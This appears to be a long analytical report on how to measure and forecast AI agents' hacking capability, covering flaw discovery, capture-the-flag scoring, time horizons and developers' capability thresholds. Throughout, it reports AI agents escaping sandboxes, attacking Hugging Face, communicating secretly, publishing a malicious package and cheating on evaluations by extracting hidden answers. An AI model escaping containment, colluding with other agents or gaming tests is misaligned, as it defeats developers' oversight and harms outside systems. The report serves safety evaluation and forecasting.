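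Rerunning the 2024 experiment on the same 15 flaws would no longer be fair, because newer models' training data probably describes those flaws. *AgentXploit* (2026) is better designed to measure the gap. It tests agents on 72 flaws in three ways: finding the flaw, exploiting it with a full specification, and doing both from the start.

Finding flaws without a description is still difficult. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a test on web applications whose source code it couldn't see, and GPT-6 Astra found 32.0%. GPT-4 had identified a third of its flaws, but the flaws were different, so the similar percentages don't show that models have stopped improving at finding them. OpenAI's Linux run is better evidence that the gap has narrowed, because its agents found the 948 flaws themselves before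 exploiting them.

### Why "new" is not a level of difficulty

The SQL injection flaw in the Claude incidents was new but easy to find. How hard a flaw is to find depends on the code and how thoroughly people have searched it. Once a flaw is known, the difficulty of exploiting it depends on the flaw itself and the defences around it. A published race condition in the Linux kernel, for example, can take weeks to exploit reliably.

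Claude Opus 4.6 found new flaws in Firefox, one of the most carefully tested programs in the world, but it exploited only one of the 193 known kernel flaws in *ExploitGym*. If we ranked achievements by novelty, we would wrongly expect a model that finds new flaws in Firefox to exploit known ones easily.

Choice is one reason why new flaws can be easier. An agent with an assigned flaw has to exploit that one, however awkward it is, while an agent that searches for itself can discard the awkward ones. Suppose that one flaw in ten is easy to exploit. An agent with one assigned flaw has a 10% chance of getting an easy one. An agent that finds 20 flaws has an 88% chance that at least one is easy:

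P(at least one easy flaw) = 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

In OpenAI's Linux run, the model had so many vulnerabilities to work with that it could fail on 45% of them and still produce a remarkable total. Bot Mutiny reports that it reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built exploits for 948. Trail of Bits saw the same pattern on a small scale when GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from up-to-date virtualisation software. The model found six new flaws over about 12 hours and used three. Of the others, one was unreliable, one needed a feature that the tester had switched off, and one could do little more than crash the program.

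An agent in a sandbox has less choice of target, since it can attack only the software that confines it. The larger and less tested that software is, the more flaws the agent will have to choose from. Firecracker is small and well tested, which is probably why Trail of Bits' model failed against it, although the model's skills had not changed.

Irregular, the firm whose test environments appeared in the Claude incidents, grades its tasks by difficulty, not novelty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware in which a task may require a new flaw or a known one. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy tasks, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy tasks, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, so the grades below Elite were almost no use for predicting which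 tasks it would solve. Grading by difficulty is the right idea, but people are not yet good at predicting which tasks will be difficult for models.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

After Anthropic published Mythos Preview's discoveries, the security start-up AISLE tested whether those discoveries required such a powerful model. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that small, cheap models that anyone can download recovered much of the same analysis when given the isolated code containing the flaws. AISLE sells a system for finding flaws, so it has an interest in showing that the choice of model matters less than the system around it, but it accepts that Anthropic's results are real.

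The obvious reply is that whoever isolates the code has already done most of the searching. Judging one suspicious function is much easier than finding it in a large program, and false alarms widen the gap. Suppose one function in a program of 10,000 has a serious flaw, and a small model has a 90% chance of flagging it but also flags 5% of the sound functions. Searching the whole program would produce about 500 false alarms, with the real flaw probably among them.

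Someone has to separate real flaws from false alarms, and a model that can build exploits helps with this because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms. It also thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies more in avoiding false alarms and judging severity than in spotting flaws. Epoch AI is more confident about exploit development, where it puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

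Curl, a data transfer program built into many other products, was a hard test because its developers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one new flaw, of low severity, and reported four others that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. But curl may have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

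AISLE's experiment weakens the inference from a breach to the agent's skill. If a cheap model can recognise a flaw once it looks in the right place, then someone with a large enough budget can make up for some missing skill by running the model on many pieces of code and separating real flaws from false alarms. A new flaw found by thousands of agents is therefore partly evidence of how much someone spent.

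### New flaws in bulk

Spending on searches for security flaws rose sharply in 2026, as did the number of new flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026).

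Clubic also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the number of flaws doubled, a steady share means that attackers exploited roughly 1,400, about twice as many as the year before. The other 98.6% are not necessarily hard to exploit, since attackers ignore flaws for many reasons, as the discussion of EPSS explained. Still, most new vulnerabilities are never used in an attack, and finding one is a smaller achievement than the word "zero-day" suggests.

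A breach through a previously unknown flaw is also weaker evidence of capability when the software has more such flaws to find. In the earlier invented example, a strong agent found the only unknown flaw in 50% of runs and a weak one in 2%, a likelihood ratio of 25. If the software had ten such flaws, each found independently at those same rates, the strong agent would find at least one in almost every run and the weak agent in 18% of runs. The ratio would fall to about 5.5, even though each flaw would be as hard to find as before.

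By contrast, fixing flaws makes the remaining ones harder to find. Once developers have repaired everything that current tools can find, finding another flaw takes a better tool or a much longer search. Mozilla had already used earlier AI models on Firefox when GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity. Finding those 81 is better evidence of ability than finding the same number in a program that nobody had searched. It also shows that Firefox still had many flaws after the earlier searches.

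It is becoming harder to tell known flaws from new ones. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI's model found. When RAND did its study, two groups rarely found the same flaw, and a flaw could stay secret for years. Now many defenders and attackers run copies of the same few models, which will tend to find the same flaws. An agent may therefore discover a flaw in its sandbox by itself when two or three others have already found it that month.

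## Capture-the-flag scoring: points, first solves and human hours

Designers of capture-the-flag challenges often misjudge how hard their own challenges are, so many competitions let the results set the points. CTFd, a popular platform for running competitions, offers dynamic scoring as a remedy. A dynamic challenge loses value each time another team solves it, and CTFd's *Dynamic Value* gives the formula:

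value = [(minimum − start) / decay²] × solves² + start

The platform rounds the result up and never goes below the minimum, which the challenge reaches when the number of solves equals the decay. For a challenge with a start of 500 points, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50:

value after 10 solves = (−400 / 2,500) × 100 + 500 = 484

value after 40 solves = (−400 / 2,500) × 1,600 + 500 = 244

The first ten solves reduce the challenge's value by only 16 points, while the last ten before it reaches the minimum reduce it by 144. CTFd chose this curve so that hard challenges would lose value slowly at first. Each reduction also applies to teams that have already solved the challenge, so the first team to solve it ends up with the same points as the fortieth.

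Other competitions reduce points differently. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula* (2026) has the same starting and minimum points but subtracts a flat 10 for each additional solve. A challenge would be worth about 400 points after ten solves and about 100 after 40. So points can rank the challenges within one competition, but they mean little outside it.

Both formulas use the number of teams that solved a challenge but not the number that tried it. On CTFd, a challenge that 10 teams solve is worth 484 points whether 15 or 1,000 teams entered. A challenge that nobody solves stays at 500 points, even if no team tried it.

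Dynamic scores also depend on who is competing, which has changed quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes challenges that novices and technically trained people had found very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them using an agent such as Claude Code. Agents also compete on their own, and the developers of one, CAI, reported that it won several international competitions, including one with a $50,000 prize.

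Suppose 10 human teams solve the challenge above, and then 40 more teams solve it with agents. Its value falls from 484 points to 100, although the challenge hasn't changed. CTFd ignores solves by hidden accounts, so an organiser could keep a purely human score by giving agents hidden accounts. But this wouldn't help if human teams use agents without saying so.

Fixed labels have the opposite problem, because they stay the same while the solvers improve. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* summarises internal tests in which leading models scored near zero on the "hard" tier until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. The tasks were presumably still hard for people, but by then a model solving one was no longer remarkable.

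### First-solve time

Cybench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2024, measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Its 40 tasks come from past competitions and have first-solve times ranging from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In the first tests, models working without hints solved only tasks with first-solve times of 11 minutes or less. Leading models have since solved nearly all of Cybench, and Epoch AI found that many of the cybersecurity benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to their maximum scores.

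First-solve times are attractive because competitions already record them and no expert has to estimate anything. But the fastest of many teams isn't typical. If the median team needs four hours and one standard deviation in teams' times is a factor of two, the fastest of 100 teams will need only about three-quarters of an hour. The fastest team is also a group of people, and they may have started the task late because they were working on another one.

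This affected the first estimates of how long a hacking task AI models could complete. In a discussion of Peters (2025), *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a reader objected that Cybench's times were hard to compare with other human completion times. Peters agreed. He had relied mainly on Cybench's times to estimate the length of other competition tasks, and he thought this could be a large part of why his results for hacking were so much lower than METR's for software engineering.

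First-solve times from new competitions will be even harder to interpret. If agents can enter, the fastest solver may be an agent, and its time wouldn't measure human effort.

### How the time-horizon method works

METR also measures tasks by how long they take humans, but it does so to compare models rather than tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

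The testers first find out how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Then it runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

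log [p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. A better model has a higher α, and β sets how much its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, which gives the horizon:

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% reliability were roughly five times shorter than at 50%, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

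These percentages are averages over many tasks and can be a poor guide to any one of them. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks in the range of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's results on the level-3 tasks in SandboxEscapeBench were similarly uneven.

Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, a breach that would take a human five minutes is nearly as strong evidence of capability as one that would take 25.

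The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the trend.

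### Current horizons for hacking

In July 2025, Peters estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks that take humans six minutes half the time, and that this task length was doubling about every five months. Peters later listed the limits of this exploratory work in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), including that each model had only one attempt per task, that the human times relied heavily on AI estimates, and that all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions.

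Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, has since repeated the exercise with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, so a horizon is hard to interpret without the token budget.

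UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter threshold of 80% success and a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. Its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend on one unusual result.

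Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that the tasks could no longer measure them properly. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a horizon.

The same models did worse on tasks that the institute grades by difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives average success rates at the "Expert" level of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks that take people longest are evidently not always the hardest for models.

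METR's trend covers software tasks in general, including some cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, based on 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

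| Source | Tasks | Doubling time | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Five hacking benchmarks | about 5 months | 6 minutes at 50% |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months since 2024 | about 3 hours at 50% |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | Hacking tasks of up to 12 hours | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 16 minutes at 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5; later models too good to measure |
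| METR, January 2026 | 228 software tasks | 4.3 months since 2023 | unreliable above 16 hours |
| METR, November 2026 | A longer set of software tasks | 3.6 months | about a work week |

The doubling times agree far better than the horizons, which differ in success threshold, budget and kind of task.

### Placing one breach on the scale

On 8–9 July 2026, OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet through a flaw, less than 47 hours after the company had rebuilt its package proxy. This doesn't make it a 47-hour task, because the scale uses the time one person would need, and here many agents were working at once. METR also says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

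To measure the human time, someone would have to hire perhaps 20 professional penetration testers and give each a copy of the sandbox with the same version of the proxy. The testers should have the same tools and access as the agents, and no source code. Nobody should tell them that the proxy has a flaw, because nobody told the agents.

The testers' prior knowledge would be harder to match. METR assumes that the person doing its tasks has little or no context, like a new hire, but OpenAI's research model had already practised on the product during training. A tester who had used the product for weeks might find the flaw in an afternoon, while an equally skilled newcomer might take two weeks. We would have to decide which tester the agents resembled more.

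Even a good human time would give only the task's length. The model's horizon depends on how often it succeeds at tasks of that length, so the experimenters would also have to run single agents many times and count the successes. The table assumes a typical tester needs 40 hours, an invented figure, and uses the slope of 0.6 from above.

| Success rate of a single agent | Implied 50% time horizon |
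|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 10% | 3.2 hours |
| 1% | 12 minutes |
| 0.1% | 49 seconds |

The same breach is consistent with any of these horizons. The last one is hard to believe, because a model that fails half of all 49-second tasks would hardly ever find a new flaw in a commercial product. The curve probably isn't accurate that far from 50%, and METR's six runs per task are too few to measure a success rate of one in 1,000. But the breach came from a group of more than 1,000 agents, so the low success rates remain possible.

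### Why no published breach has a length in hours

The number of attempts matters because breaches become public when they succeed. A benchmark's designers choose the tasks first and then count both successes and failures. With a breach, somebody defines the task after the success, when the failed attempts may be hard to identify. Using the full human time for the breach as the model's time horizon would treat a lucky run as typical.

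Nobody has published a human baseline for any of these incidents. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that there is no baseline for comparing the speed of the Hugging Face attack, or of the response, with human speed. RAND's median of 22 days can't serve as one because it excludes the time spent searching for the flaw.

Another problem with the experiment is that most of the testers might find nothing. Suppose that 20 testers search for up to 40 hours each, and two succeed, after nine hours and 16 hours. METR's measure, the geometric mean of the successful times, would be 12 hours. But the group would have worked about 745 hours in total, or roughly 370 hours per success. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts in METR's data raised horizons by 28–47%. The correction would be much larger for a search that usually fails.

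How long a task would take a professional also depends on what is public. Before publication, finding the kernel flaw that other OpenAI agents used on 19 July and building an exploit for it could have taken a professional weeks. The agents had a public exploit, so what they did should be measured by the much shorter time a professional would need to adapt it.

METR doesn't count a task as long if many people could easily split it between them. By its definition, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and it treats searching for needles in a 10-million-word haystack the same way. Looking for a flaw in a large program is partly that kind of search. Hundreds of agents can each examine a different part, so the total hours may reflect the program's size more than any agent's skill.

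By this definition, an easy breach can be a longer task than a hard one. Claude Mythos 5 needed no new flaw to publish its malicious package, but each step depended on the one before, and the model carried its plan through about 1,400 actions. Nobody has timed a person on that task, but it would plausibly take hours and be hard to divide, whereas a lucky guess about a proxy's weak point might take minutes.

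Evaluators who measure time horizons also treat breaches as a nuisance. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment as cheating, and one of the model's methods was to extract hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR reported that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how cheating runs were detected and treated. Counting them as failures lowers the horizon, even though some of them show the ability that matters in a sandbox escape.

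### The case for converting anyway

Human hours would still put very different breaches on one axis. CVSS can't score the interface that o1-preview found, and competition points have no meaning for the Hugging Face attack, but a professional could in principle be timed on either one. Forecasters already use this axis. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a software horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative. The work-week tasks that Faisal reports would put the result at about her 80th percentile. Forecasters could use a breach's length in hours directly in such a forecast, which they couldn't do with a CVSS score of 5.3.

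The estimate wouldn't have to be very precise. Because horizons have grown exponentially, an error in human time translates into a delay of some number of doublings:

error in months = log₂(error factor) × doubling time

With UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast by less than six months, and a tenfold error moves it by nearly 16.

Knowing how many hours a breach would take a human would also help predict when other people could repeat it. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time of testing, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. If a breach would take a human about as long as the longest tasks the leading models can complete, a forecaster might expect a model that anyone can download to manage it within a year.

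Ramez Naam, a critic of these forecasts, thinks the axis itself is misleading. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR accepts part of this criticism. It says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

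Naam's figures are a reason to distrust long time horizons measured on benchmarks, but they also make timed breaches more valuable. Breaching a real company is messy work that nobody designed as a test. If professionals needed a week to repeat such a breach, that would be some evidence of what agents can do outside a benchmark, provided the number of attempts was known.

It seems worth trying first to convert breaches into human hours where the starting point is easy to rebuild. Someone could recreate o1-preview's broken challenge, give it to ten professionals, and have a usable time within days. The proxy flaws are much less promising because an estimate for one of them would probably span a factor of ten or more. The resulting uncertainty of 16 months is longer than the 11 months between GPT-5's release and the escape.

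## Capability thresholds and forecasts that name kinds of exploit

Nobody has measured how long these breaches would take a professional, but AI companies still have to decide when a model's hacking ability has become dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a written policy that sets capability thresholds and requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. OpenAI's thresholds name the kinds of exploit a model must be able to produce to reach them, so we can compare the public breaches closely with their wording.

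### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model at the High level can either develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" (remote exploits work over a network) or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

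A Critical model must meet one of two harder conditions in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The first is that the model can produce, "without human intervention", working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

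The two levels also require safeguards at different times. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. The July breach happened during development.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its cyber level by harm and doesn't mention any kind of exploit. A model reaches the level when it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model that caused severe harm with stolen passwords would therefore qualify, but one that found new flaws might not if they were of little use to attackers. Google requires deployment safeguards at this level only for external release, so an accident in an internal test could happen without breaking the rule.

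Google has a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it is so good at learning about its surroundings and getting around basic oversight that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google assesses risky internal uses of models at this level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. None concerns hacking, which Anthropic covers in a separate framework that sorts models into tiers. Anthropic published that framework to comply with a Californian law.

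METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers rather than a recommendation, uses human time instead. A model reaches its cyber tier when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours, and when its attacks cost no more than hiring experts. Judging by results from Lyptus Research and UK AISI, models had probably met the first condition by the spring of 2026, but those results don't show whether they had met the second. A model could reach this tier without finding a new flaw in real software.

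### What the key words demand

Whether a flaw is a zero-day depends on the date. SecurityBrief UK reports an example from Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used logging program, would have been a major gain for an attacker before its disclosure, but would be no gain now that ordinary scanners can find it. The ability to produce a zero-day is also no longer rare among leading models, since agents can find and exploit new Linux flaws for about $1,280 each.

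The Critical rating therefore depends largely on what "hardened" means, and OpenAI's August and September statements on the rating don't define it. One sensible test would be whether developers have already searched the software with current AI tools and fixed what they found. Firefox would pass this test, but the package proxy that OpenAI's agents escaped through would not, since its maker published 43 flaws in the month or so after the incident.

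Severity scores such as CVSS mostly measure damage, not difficulty, so "all severity levels" may not require difficult exploits, though it sounds like it does. One of the July agents' new flaws scores only 5.3.

The condition "without human intervention" is strict if read literally. GPT-5.6-Cyber's escape from a virtual machine at Trail of Bits would fail it because a tester had to keep rebooting the frozen host, even though the tester did none of the hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model more plainly, requiring only that it work "without a person guiding each step", and the escape would meet that requirement.

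The table compares each condition with the public breach that comes closest to it.

| Condition | Closest public breach | Does the breach meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: new remote exploits against well-defended systems | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Probably, if the proxy or Hugging Face was well defended |
| OpenAI, High: help with complex, stealthy intrusions | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Complex, but too noisy to be stealthy |
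| OpenAI, Critical: new exploits in many hardened critical systems | None | One breach can't show "many" |
| OpenAI, Critical: new end-to-end strategies against hardened targets | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Arguably, depending on "hardened" |
| Google: added harm at severe scale | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | No, the damage was limited |
| METR's draft: eight-hour expert tasks, half the time | None that anyone has timed | Unknown |

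The o1-preview and Claude incidents would meet none of these conditions, because the models used open paths and basic techniques. The incidents are more relevant to Google's situational-awareness level, where the evidence is mixed. o1-preview correctly diagnosed the fault in its test environment, while Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation.

Sandbox breaches also bear on Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems. Anthropic accepts that a developer's first argument for safety may rest heavily on what its models can't do. A breach through a new vulnerability would directly weaken that argument, while one through an open connection would show that the developer needs another argument for the many cases that require no skill.

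### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

The second Critical condition is the hardest case. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the July agents had shown they could attack "hardened production environments", and the threshold also uses the word "hardened". The agents had devised the attack themselves, and nobody had given them even the broad goal of breaking into Hugging Face. Taken literally, the report describes something very close to a Critical capability.

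On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its new model Astra as Critical and called it the first model at that level. OpenAI therefore hadn't given that rating to the research model that led the July attack. In its 7 August statement, the company had kept GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, at High.

Three explanations could reconcile this. The threshold applies to a model, whereas hundreds of agents carried out the attack together. OpenAI may also have seen no point in rating a prototype it had already shut down. The Critical safeguards apply regardless of release plans, so OpenAI couldn't excuse the prototype as one never meant for release. Most likely, the technical report used "hardened" loosely, since Hugging Face was an unusually exposed target.

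OpenAI based Astra's rating on tests and expert assessments. On 7 August, 17 days after disclosing the breach, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability and stressed that Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. By September it had more evidence. OpenAI reported that in the rebuilt version of *ExploitBench*, which uses 20 more recent V8 flaws, Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an exploit chain.

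Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. In the browser, it built a complete exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control.

These results are good evidence for "zero-day" and "hardened" but weaker evidence for "many". OpenAI's announcement describes one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine, though the company also ran private benchmarks. Astra also solved none of the Elite tasks in Irregular's tests. The rating still seems right to me in substance, because a company that waited for a long list of broken systems before it accepted "many" would add its safeguards too late.

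The breach still affected Astra. The model that used a stolen signing key on OpenAI's proxy on 19 July came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It changed how it rated its models because of the test results rather than the breach.

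OpenAI also based a test on the incident, giving models the hardest *ExploitGym* tasks and leaving tempting infrastructure within reach. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into that infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3% if it made no attempts in 100 tests, or 0.3% if it made none in 1,000. Even so, Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was apparently much less likely to try to break out than Sol, its predecessor, which was rated High.

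### What forecasters expected

Forecasters underestimated hacking more than other skills. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The forecasts were about right for very hard mathematics and AI research tasks. On Cybench, the capture-the-flag benchmark, the median forecast was 62% and the best model reached 82%. With the slope of 0.6 and UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that gap of 20 percentage points corresponds to very roughly eight months of progress.

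Other predictions had no numbers to check. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025) suggested that AI vulnerability research could move from specialist tools to automated research, and then to something available to everyone at scale. OpenAI's Linux run in November 2026 fits the middle stage well. The last stage hasn't fully arrived, because companies restrict access to their best hacking models. The prediction gave no dates, so it is hard to say whether events came early or late.

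FutureSearch had a similar problem when it compared real events with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It found an unnerving number of parallels, including military contracts with a leading AI company, but conceded that nobody can measure how many details of a story came true.

OpenAI did better with a forecast tied to its own threshold. In the winter of 2025–26, it said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High, and about seven months later it rated Astra Critical.

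Evaluators then revised their estimates, mostly because of test scores. UK AISI had already shortened its estimated doubling time before the April and July disclosures, and Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

Ajeya Cotra had decided by early March that her January forecast was too conservative, so she already expected fast progress when she helped METR investigate the July breach. She wrote in August that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. She was surprised by the number of agents, their secret communication, their aims and their willingness to make sacrifices for one another. She continued to expect very rapid advances in capability. She thought that within six months, by February 2027, agents would probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that run inside an AI company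 without its permission.

Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. This is a judgement about how far the behaviour had moved, not a probability, and no agreed scale exists for checking it. Her remark in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* is easier to assess: "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." It implies that later breaches may be harder to detect, so a year without detected breaches would not be strong evidence of safety.

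Public forecasting questions tend to name an outcome rather than a kind of exploit. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...*, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation that the July agents took any OpenAI model's weights at 7%. That figure combines the chance that a theft happened with the chance that someone confirms it in time. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that an AI-led attack will steal a closed model's complete weights. Either theft could be carried out with a leaked password, so it would be a serious loss but not necessarily evidence of much skill.

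### Skill, reliability and frequency

A forecast about AI hacking may be about the hardest exploit any model can produce, how reliably a model succeeds across many targets, or how often incidents happen. Different breaches give evidence about each.

One success can be enough to establish peak skill, because it shows that the feat is possible. The useful evidence comes from breaches that exploit new vulnerabilities in software people have already searched thoroughly, or known vulnerabilities that nobody had managed to exploit. A breach through an open connection adds no evidence of peak skill. The forecaster also has to specify whether the feat is performed by a single agent or by, for example, a thousand agents with shared notes, since their peaks differ.

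Measuring an agent's reliability requires counting its failures as well as its successes. If an agent attacks one target and gets in, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 5%. Ten successes against ten targets would put the rate above 74% with 95% confidence. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its agents' exploitation attempts failed, but doesn't say how many targets they attacked. The agents also chose their targets, and an agent that picks easy ones will look more reliable than it is.

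A series of breaches through one known vulnerability would therefore be more useful here than a single breach through a new one. Investigators could list the systems that had the flaw and count how many the agent got into. Because OpenAI's Critical threshold includes the word "many", this kind of evidence is needed to judge whether an agent meets it, which is one reason tests suit the threshold better than incidents.

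For the frequency of incidents, every grade of breach counts, and the easy ones probably matter most:

expected incidents = runs × P(a way out exists) × P(agent tries) × P(success | agent tries)

When the path out is open, the last factor is close to 1 for leading models, so better hacking skill hardly changes the total. The number of runs and the models' conduct matter much more. Claude Mythos 5 got out of a weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. If a company switched from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 but ran ten times as many agents, it should expect about 80% as many incidents as before (10 × 3.1 / 39 ≈ 0.8).

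The number of incidents a forecaster records can depend on how they define an incident. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through its own sandbox's boundary to reach an unauthorised outside resource, though models had exploited several configuration problems. The April escape presumably doesn't count because a tester had asked for it. A forecaster who counted only broken boundaries would therefore record no accidental incidents at Anthropic, while one who counted unauthorised access to other organisations' systems would record four.

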